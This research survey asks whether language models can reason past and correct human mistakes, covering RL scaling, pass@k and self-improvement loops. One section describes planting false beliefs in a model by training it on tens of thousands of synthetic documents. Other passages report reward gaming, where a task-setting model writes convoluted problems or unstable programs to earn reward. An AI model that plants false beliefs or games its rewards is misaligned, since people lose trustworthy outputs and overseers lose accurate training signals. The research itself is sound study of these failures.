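Each probability measures how well the model predicts one claim's label from the labels on all the others. Consider the claims 7 × 8 = 56, 7 × 8 = 54, 12 × 5 = 60 and 12 × 5 = 50. If the labels are true, false, true and false, they follow an obvious rule, and the model might give each one a probability of 90% after seeing the other three. The logarithms of the four probabilities add up to −0.42. If the labels are true, false, false and true, they don't follow that rule, and the probabilities might be only 50%, which brings the sum down to −2.77. The contradiction count prevents the model from labelling both 7 × 8 = 56 and 7 × 8 = 54 as true, for example.

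The search begins with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score goes up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers can then train the model on the finished labels.

The most relevant result is on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A Llama model trained on its own labels reached 90.9%, close to the 92.0% it reached with the true labels. The researchers were suspicious of this result and reran the experiment on files that didn't contain the true labels, and one of them independently reproduced the finding with another model. On a different task, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, the method reached about 80%, compared with 60% for people.

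This is better evidence for self-correction than anything from voting. It suggests a model can often tell a popular mistake from the truth without anyone saying which is which. But the test has an answer key because somebody already knew the truth. The Llama model had presumably read corrections of many of these misconceptions, and perhaps the test itself, which appeared in 2021. The result makes it plausible that a model could correct the public on matters experts understand, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could correct mistaken beliefs that experts also hold.

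The method can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to pick the better poem, it did no better than chance. The contradiction count can be essential. When they removed it on a task that involved comparing responses, the model almost always ended up giving every example the same label.

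A model judging statements without true labels may pick up on a feature that stands out more than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting such judgements, including one related to Wen and colleagues' method that takes less compute, and found that none did well reliably. When the researchers asked for the accuracy of public statements that also varied in political leaning, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. In another test, the methods did worse at picking out correct arithmetic when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions.

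Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might stand out more than truth, which is the main difficulty with using mutual consistency to correct people. Most claims get the same label whether they are sorted by what is true or by what people would call true, and both sets of labels are easy to predict from a few examples. In a society that believed the Earth was flat and had a well-developed physics to match, little in the method would favor other answers over the accepted ones.

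### Planting a false belief

Researchers can test something close to the flat-Earth case by giving a model a false belief and checking whether it can correct that belief by reasoning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this with 24 false claims in *Believe It or Not* (2025). For each claim, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that treated the claim as true. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

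The claims ranged from plausible news to absurdities. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and a subtler one was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most extreme included the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The documents gave supporting details and explained away some awkward consequences, much as a real mistaken theory would.

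The trained model applied the claims in other tasks as well as repeating them. It used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the false law of gravity affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. When the researchers told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, it gave the false answer only slightly less often. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claims over four turns of conversation. The Llama model usually defended all but the most absurd claims, and often argued that Claude should accept them.

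To test whether more thinking would help, Slocum and colleagues planted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. They prompted it to think critically, consider how reliable its knowledge was, and look for contradictions with other facts. The extra thinking made almost no difference. One response mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. When the model leaned towards an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely switched to another later. The researchers suspect that current training gives reasoning models no incentive to criticize deeply held beliefs.

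This test was easier than Silver's in one respect, because each claim contradicted things the model had learned elsewhere. It could use those contradictions to find the mistake, whereas a model in a flat world might have very little to go on. That makes its failure more worrying. But the test was also harder, because 40,000 recent documents on a single claim are much more concentrated exposure than models get to most human errors. The model also had little room to reason. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because it began to repeat itself beyond that point, while OpenAI's model wrote 125 pages of reasoning about Erdős's conjecture. And nobody had trained either model to find planted errors, so the experiment can't rule out that RL would teach this.

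The results give some support to the idea that contradictions expose errors. The model held claims that clashed with basic science least firmly, and often gave them up under pressure. It held beliefs that conflicted with only a few obscure facts much more firmly, and most of the mistakes that experts still make are presumably of that sort.

How firmly a model holds a belief also depends on how it acquired it. When Slocum and colleagues described a false claim in the prompt, the model often used it but abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contains. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the beliefs still gave way to pushback more easily than those that came from training on documents. A model gets most of its human beliefs from documents, so it may struggle to abandon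 the mistaken ones and correct people.

The model that had learned the false law of gravity used this inverse cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a passage that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the passage, the model identified the law as false. It still contained the information needed to correct the mistake, but didn't use it while solving the problems.

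## Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning or only makes existing reasoning more reliable

If RL only makes a model use its existing knowledge more reliably, it might fix failures like the one with the false law of gravity, but it is less obvious that RL could lead a model to ideas it never had. Researchers have argued about whether RL does more than that since January 2025, when DeepSeek-AI published its results.

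DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose by more than 60 percentage points when DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and a tidy format. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning, because the company suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could find. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the trained model's accuracy further, from 77.9% to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's.

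The model rechecks its work in one solution to an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides, gets a fourth-degree equation, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The word "wait" suddenly became more common in its responses during training. The reward did not favour rechecking itself, so the habit presumably spread because solutions that included it were right more often.

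Base models can already recheck their work without reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a response from the base model Qwen2.5-7B to an AIME problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model first gets −88/3. It notes that the number of residents can't be negative, tries again, reaches the impossible equation 900 = 1924, and gets the right answer, 73, on its third try. This response shows that RL could have made rechecking common without introducing it, but it doesn't show that base models recheck often, because Yue and colleagues selected it by hand from 2,048 attempts.

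### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers try to separate new abilities from more reliable ones with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99.4%.

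Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are right and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of those choices contain only wrong attempts, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. This estimate is less noisy than one from a single set of three attempts, because it uses all ten. A test's score is the average over its problems.

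Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it might have a 90% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. Its expected score on one attempt would rise from 2% to 72%, but the share of problems it would be expected to solve at least once in 256 attempts would fall from 99.4% to 80%.

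### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion to versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics tests when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems in one test than its trained version did. Models for programming and for questions about images showed the same pattern.

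They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage that it solved.

| Training steps | With one attempt | At least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model made most of its gain early and didn't lose much until late. With three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, it even outperformed the base model over 256 attempts, though by less than one percentage point.

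The trained models mostly solved problems that their base models could also solve. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues also checked, on only two problems, how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they resembled the ones it was most likely to write. They conclude that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that the model loses the ability to produce some others.

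The limit doesn't seem to come from the model's size. DeepSeek trained a small Qwen model to imitate solutions written by its much larger reasoning model, and the trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts. The small model could learn new ways of reasoning from the larger model's solutions.

### Lucky guesses

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing, which would favour the base model in these comparisons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 64% of the time.

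Yue and colleagues removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the pattern remained. They then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Leaving aside one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution to five of the six problems the base model had answered, and to four of the six the trained model had answered.

Even a solution that looks sound may be partly luck. In its answer about the town, the base model adds up the owners of the four items and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel and the answer comes out right. Yue and colleagues present this as a correct solution. The method is correct, but an answer that depends on two errors cancelling doesn't show that the model can solve the problem.

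Lucky guesses therefore probably inflate the base models' scores on the AIME. They can't explain the programming results, though, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

Some of what RL adds on a single attempt may come from learning the answer format the checker accepts rather than from better reasoning. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was correct. This more generous scoring raised the base model's results on every test. They attribute part of the early gain from RL to the model learning this format.

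### Longer training and more varied tasks

Another reply is that RL needs more time. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the complaint that many studies stop after a few hundred steps, before the model can develop new abilities. In the best-known attempt at longer training, *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues trained a model for many more steps and on a wider variety of tasks. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, but levelled off on others.

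Training length alone can't explain the difference, because in Yue and colleagues' experiment more training made the results over 256 attempts worse. Chen and colleagues saw the same thing after training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the 5th pass and the 20th, its accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its score over 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

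They explain this with the pass@k formula. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in eight has only about a 1 in 700 trillion chance of failing 256 times in a row, so more training on that problem can't noticeably raise its score over 256 attempts. The training does make the model's solutions more alike, however, and the model can then lose rare solutions to other problems. A more varied supply of hard problems might delay this, which would help reconcile ProRL with the other results.

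Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. The model became able to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Chance accounts for some of these gains, since a model with a 1 in 1,000 probability of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time and may succeed when tested again.

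Chen and colleagues' other experiment is stronger evidence that RL can extend what a model solves. They trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and the score over 256 attempts rose above the base model's on two harder tests. DeepSeek's update rule subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, which leaves zero when every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing from these problems. Chen and colleagues skipped the subtraction and gave every wrong attempt −1. This makes the failed attempts less likely and leaves more probability for other attempts, which may include a correct solution the model hasn't tried.

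Their full method produced modest gains. Within 256 attempts, the model trained with it solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for the model trained with DeepSeek's rule. On three larger tests, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point.

### Teaching a model to combine skills

The clearest evidence that RL can teach something new comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control which skills the model has beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model functions that transform strings of letters. For example, one function might reverse a word and another might repeat its last letter, so applying both in that order to "cat" gives "tacc". They then used RL to train the model on problems that required combining functions. The model learned combinations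 it had never seen, including longer chains than any in the RL training. It also became better at combining skills in a different task, provided it already had that task's basic skills. Training it to imitate the same data had none of these effects.

Whether RL adds new reasoning depends a lot on the training problems. Yuan and colleagues found that RL on single functions doesn't teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills.

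Yuan and colleagues think the negative results come largely from testing models on tasks where the base model already does well over many attempts. That is plausible for some of Yue and colleagues' tests, since their 7-billion-parameter base model solved 96.2% of one set of 500 competition problems within 256 attempts, which left RL almost nothing to add. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from controlled experiments. RL extended what the model could solve in 128 attempts only if the original training text had covered the task thinly and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's ability.

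In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens. RL led the model to merge steps, so that it turned "bae" directly into "a", although no example had shown it this shortcut. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, but the model trained with RL solved some within 16.

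The shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, so a study that stopped early would have missed them. They hardly developed when Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the original training so that simplifying steps were about as frequent but followed one another less often. The researchers found similar results when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, simplified logic circuits. On 7 of 9 test circuits, Qwen3-4B correctly applied a shortcut it had never needed during RL.

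This is convincing evidence that RL can build a procedure the model didn't practically have. However, the problems were hard because of the limit on length. With more room, the base model might have solved many of them one step at a time, so the experiment shows RL finding a shorter route to answers that the known rules already implied. (Much of mathematics also consists of working out what known rules imply.)

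Other experiments give less encouraging results. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL enabled a model that could already link two problems to link three to five, but did not teach linking to a model that had seen no examples of it. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) helps explain the conflict with Yuan and colleagues. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the combined test problems in 64 attempts.

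After identical RL, two of the models still solved nothing, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, was right 48% of the time. Qu found in the logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL began. Those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to build on. Another model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 6% of the time after 100 worked examples of combined problems, and RL then raised this to 45%. Besides knowing the parts, these models had to combine them correctly now and then, by luck or from examples, before RL could make them good at it.

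Results in ordinary mathematics are mixed. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems instead of single ones raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models much better at individual skills but didn't help them with problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

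Researchers have also looked inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable connection with reasoning early in RL and a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. These findings could both be right because they concern different things.

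### What the dispute means for discovery

Even if RL only made models more reliable, it could still lead to discoveries. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on other problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed on about one attempt in three. The model hasn't learned a new kind of step, but its proof is new knowledge if nobody had proved the theorem before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that improving the basic steps can make complex problems solvable. OpenAI's model now refutes the unit distance conjecture in almost half of its long attempts, though that figure doesn't show how much of its ability came from RL.

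Reliability is most valuable when checking is slow, because somebody still has to recognize the right attempt. A model that is right 2% of the time will produce about 5 right solutions and 251 wrong ones in 256 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' tests, an answer key identified the right ones, but an open problem has no answer key. Mathematicians who needed a day to check each proof would take more than eight months to check all 256. If RL raised the success rate to 50%, they would need to check about two on average to find a correct one.

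When checking an answer takes little time and compute, one success is enough, so a researcher should care more about pass@k at a large k than about accuracy on one attempt. RL that makes a model's solutions too similar could make discovery less likely. A researcher with a good proof checker might do better by splitting attempts between the base model and its RL-trained version.

A good idea earns no reward if the model never samples it. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. But if the chance is 1 in 10^30, training will almost certainly end before the model finds it. AlphaGo Zero could explore by adding random noise to its choices because a Go player has at most 362 moves. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each of thousands of steps,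 so random changes mostly produce nonsense. Training on human text makes the model's attempts sensible enough to earn rewards, but also keeps them close to what people have written.

This affects some parts of a correction more than others. A model can easily state in one sentence that a conjecture is false, but the counterexample that proves it may be extremely rare among the model's attempts.

Search can make such ideas easier to reach. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step proof right half the time. It would need about 1,000 attempts to get the whole proof right in one go. If a verifier can check each step, the model can keep each correct step and retry only the wrong ones, which would take about 20 attempts at single steps. Lean can check steps this way, but a valid step may not bring the proof any closer to completion. The search therefore also needs a way to judge which unfinished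 proofs are promising, as AlphaGo Zero's network did for positions in Go.

Practice at combining skills could also help, especially with discoveries like Swanson's about fish oil, which connect separate specialities. A model might practise on specialities that people have already connected, then try pairs that nobody has connected. The experiments with strings and digits make this worth trying, but problems in medicine and chemistry aren't already divided into separate operations, with a program to check the result.

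New data can help more directly. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems and then continued with RL. Averaged over five models, this raised the score over 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points compared with the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

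Learning from a teacher works because the teacher can already show how to solve the problems. Nobody can do that for a question at the edge of human knowledge, so the new data would have to come from another source, such as an experiment. Yue and colleagues, whose results are the main evidence against RL as companies now practise it, suggest letting models interact with an environment over many steps, and cite Silver and Sutton. In Silver's flat-Earth example, a model might say the Earth is round in one of a billion attempts. If it also had records of ships arriving in places that no flat map could explain, it might say so in one of fifty, which is often enough for RL to reinforce.

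## Self-improvement loops in current systems

People usually have to supply new data to train a model, such as a teacher's solutions or records of voyages. Many researchers would like a model to produce its own training material, so that each version helps improve the next. People often have this kind of self-improvement loop in mind when they imagine an AI reasoning its way past human knowledge. The loops researchers have built differ mainly in what material the system feeds back and in how its quality is checked.

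### A model's own correct answers

An early loop trained a language model on its own reasoning from questions it had answered correctly. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. They showed it a few worked examples, then had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each of thousands of questions. If the answer matched the answer key, they kept the reasoning. They trained GPT-J on the kept reasoning, had the trained model try the questions again, and repeated the process until the model stopped improving.

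One round of training can prepare the model for the next. In addition problems, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Gains on other tasks were uneven. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, nearly matching a model thirty times larger that had trained on the answers. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

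The loop stops when the model can't solve any more of its training questions, since it learns nothing from the ones it fails. The researchers gave the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and asked it to write reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on that reasoning, with the hint removed, as if it had found the answer itself. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5% but made little difference on GSM8K.

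This method could teach a model the mistakes in an answer key. One CommonsenseQA question says that Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, then asks where he might have been. The options include an airport and a train station, and the key accepts only the train station. A model that reasonably chose the airport would receive the key's answer as a hint, write an argument for it, and train on that argument.

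Even a correct answer key doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. A random guess on a five-option question is right 20% of the time, and the loop then keeps whatever reasoning came before it. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts in order to collect more right answers, the model's written steps for arithmetic problems degenerated into nonsense and it stopped improving.

### Tasks that a model sets itself

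STaR needed people to write thousands of questions and answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model set its own tasks. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The system accepts the task if the program runs without an error, avoids certain risky functions and gives the same output twice. The model then has to work out the output from the program and input, or find an input that makes the program produce a given output. A third kind of task asks for a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks all the answers.

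The model also earns a reward for setting useful tasks. If it solves a task in a share s of its attempts, the reward for setting that task is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns a reward of 0.75, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. As the model improves, old tasks become too easy and it has to set harder ones to earn the same reward.

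This loop started from a single program that returns its input, and raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 40.2 to 50.4 on standard tests of programming and mathematics. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the model hadn't practised directly. The final score was 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 human-collected problems.

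But those two models had different starting points. When Zhao and colleagues began with the same general-purpose Qwen model as the earlier team, their model scored 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the earlier team's. In that comparison, self-set tasks were nearly as good as human ones. The "zero" in the name applies only to the reinforcement learning, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

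Larger models gained more from the loop. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tasks like those used in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones were still improving. Learning to set better tasks contributed little. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter general-purpose model only to solve tasks, not to set them, its final score was 1.4 points lower.

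Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, tried to make the model a better judge of its own ability. It had to predict how many of eight attempts at each new task would succeed, and it earned more the closer it came. If it predicted five successes and three attempts succeeded, for example, it earned 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. (This formula alone would give full marks for setting trivial tasks and predicting eight successes, so the prompt also asked for medium difficulty.)

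If every attempt failed and the task looked especially difficult and unfamiliar, the system could get a solution from a 32-billion-parameter model. It used this help on only 157 of 12,800 tasks. Over 200 training steps, a 3-billion-parameter model's average in mathematics rose from 21.0 to 32.3 with the help and to 28.0 without it. Using the help more often lowered the final average to 27.9. Because this version of the loop relied on solutions from a stronger model, it couldn't continue in the same way once the smaller model had caught up.

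These loops need Python to find the right answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without it. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The most common of the Solver's ten answers becomes the answer key. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger earns

1 − 2 · |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing similar questions. A problem on which five of ten answers agree earns 1 before the penalty, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven answers agreed.

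After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, but in the fourth round its average fell from 49.1 to 46.5. The answer keys had also become less accurate. In a sample that GPT-4o checked, 79% were right after the first round and 63% after the third. This isn't surprising, because the Challenger is rewarded for finding problems on which the Solver's answers disagree, and a vote is least reliable on those problems.

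Wrong keys can't be the whole explanation. The smallest model in the study began to decline when 70.6% of its keys were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only about half were right. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that training only on a model's own material also makes its output less varied. In *R-Diverse* (2026), a modified loop designed to keep the questions varied was still improving after five rounds, while R-Zero's score had fallen to 42.9. This supports their suspicion, although five rounds is a short test.

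### Why unfiltered output makes a model worse

Variety can disappear by chance when each model trains only on the previous model's texts. Suppose one in every 1,000 texts mentions a certain fact. A model learns this proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 new texts, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can recover it. If one text does mention the fact, there is the same 37% chance of losing it in the next generation. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

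Researchers call this model collapse. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors copy, and they tend to overproduce whatever is already common. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the problem affects larger models too, and even a small share of machine-written text can contribute to it. Keeping the original human text in the training data helps a lot, because each generation can learn the rare material again.

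A chain of models that trained on each other's unfiltered output would tend to lose minority views first. This would be especially harmful in a model that is supposed to correct people, because a true belief that most people reject is by definition rare in the record. Ancient writers had proposed that the Earth moves, and Copernicus could cite them because people had kept copying their work.

A verifier removes wrong answers before the model trains on them. It also supplies extra information, which is why the model can improve by training on its own output. But a verifier that checks only correctness doesn't protect variety, so reinforcement learning can lose rare correct solutions even when the verifier is always right.

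What the verifier checks also matters. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a loop like Absolute Zero's, where a model writes Python programs and predicts their output. They varied the reward and whether a filter was on. The filter accepted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Before training, the model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly on a separate test. The table gives its accuracy after training.

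| What the rewards depended on | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Python's actual output | 71% | 0.2% |
| The model's own answers | 67% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, the loop failed even when Python graded the answers. The model began to write programs whose output depended on accidents, such as the order in which Python listed the members of a set. Such questions have no stable right answer, so the model couldn't learn from the grades. When the reward depended on agreement between the model's own answers, as in the majority-vote experiments, the model learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

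This second reward's success with the filter is more surprising. Pu and colleagues conclude that choosing the right tasks matters more for stability than designing the reward. That seems right for their experiment, but the filter only ensures that a question has a definite answer. The model's most common answer to a clear question about a short program is presumably right often enough to be worth learning. The question of the Earth's shape also has a definite answer, so such a filter wouldn't stop a model in the flat world from training on "flat".

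The damage can also stay hidden from a team that watches only its test scores. When the researchers let through 5% of the tasks that the filter would have rejected, the gap between the model's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the separate test didn't collapse until they let through about 40%. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a related danger, in which a model's other abilities can get worse while the score it trains on is still rising.

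### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a better verifier than any used in these loops, and it let AlphaProof start from about a hundred thousand human proofs and produce a hundred million of its own. A language model first translated a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on the ones Lean accepted, which helped it with harder statements. A bad translation did little harm because it usually still gave AlphaProof a definite statement to prove or disprove.

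This loop rewards a disproof as much as a proof, so it doesn't favour statements that mathematicians believe. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. DeepMind ran the loop again during the competition, training the system on variations of each problem until it found a full solution. This took up to three days for some problems, while the contestants had nine hours in total. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

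A perfect proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that, because of this, loops in which a model invents its own theorems eventually stop producing improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover to solve as many of 3,323 fixed problems as possible. For every problem the prover hadn't solved, a second model, the Conjecturer, wrote an easier related one for it to practise on. When the Conjecturer was rewarded only for writing problems that were hard for the prover but that it could sometimes solve, it learned to write convoluted ones. By late in training, more than 80% of its problems had conclusions of the form "A or B", and practising on them no longer helped the prover.

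The researchers added a third model, the Guide, which scored how relevant and clearly stated each practice problem was. The Conjecturer's reward became

(1 − s) × Guide's score

where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the reward was zero if no attempt succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. Suppose the prover solves two practice problems in a quarter of its attempts. If the Guide gives a clean one 0.9 and a convoluted one 0.1, they earn 0.675 and 0.075, although the prover finds them equally hard.

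With this change, the loop kept solving new problems for 200 rounds. In fewer than 80, it passed the highest level that the researchers estimated ordinary RL could reach. The small prover eventually solved more of the problems than a model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts each. This comparison favors the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at every problem and trained on its successes. However, the same small model had similar opportunities under ordinary RL and levelled off lower.

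The loop still relied partly on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues read the invented problems during a long trial run, noted their flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions. The 3,323 problems ranged from school to undergraduate mathematics, so the loop was working towards what people could already do.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats mathematics as a network in which related theorems are neighbours. If the network is well connected and the prover can usually extend what it knows to neighbouring theorems, the number of theorems it has proved can grow exponentially. This helps explain when a self-improvement loop won't get stuck, but the number of theorems is a poor measure of knowledge, because a system could prove 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on indefinitely. Chen and Li therefore also propose a way to steer the system towards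 more varied theorems.

### Programs and algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs through evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the best programs so far and asks for changes, then runs the new versions and keeps the promising ones for later prompts. The language model's parameters stay the same throughout this process.

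AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

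AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, the model that writes AlphaEvolve's programs, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is an example of an AI system helping to build its successor, but on a small scale. If every round saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. It would probably take more, because the easiest savings usually come first.

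Another DeepMind project, led by Junhyuk Oh, used a neural network instead of human designers to produce the rule that tells a reinforcement learning system how to change after each experience. Many copies of a game-playing system learned by following the rule, and the researchers adjusted the network to raise the copies' scores. The rule developed on 57 Atari games beat the best human-designed rules on those games and also did well on games not used in training.

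This work, published in *Nature* in 2025, bears directly on the hope that AI will improve how AI learns. The verifier was the score in each game. The new rule trained game-playing agents, but it didn't produce a better way of finding rules, which would have been the second iteration of the loop.

### Training on a single open problem

Researchers train most of these systems on many problems, hoping to make them better at new ones. TTT-Discover, which researchers at Stanford, Nvidia and elsewhere introduced in January 2026, instead trains a model on the single problem it is meant to solve. The model proposes solutions, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the model's parameters during the search. The model often starts a new attempt from a good earlier solution.

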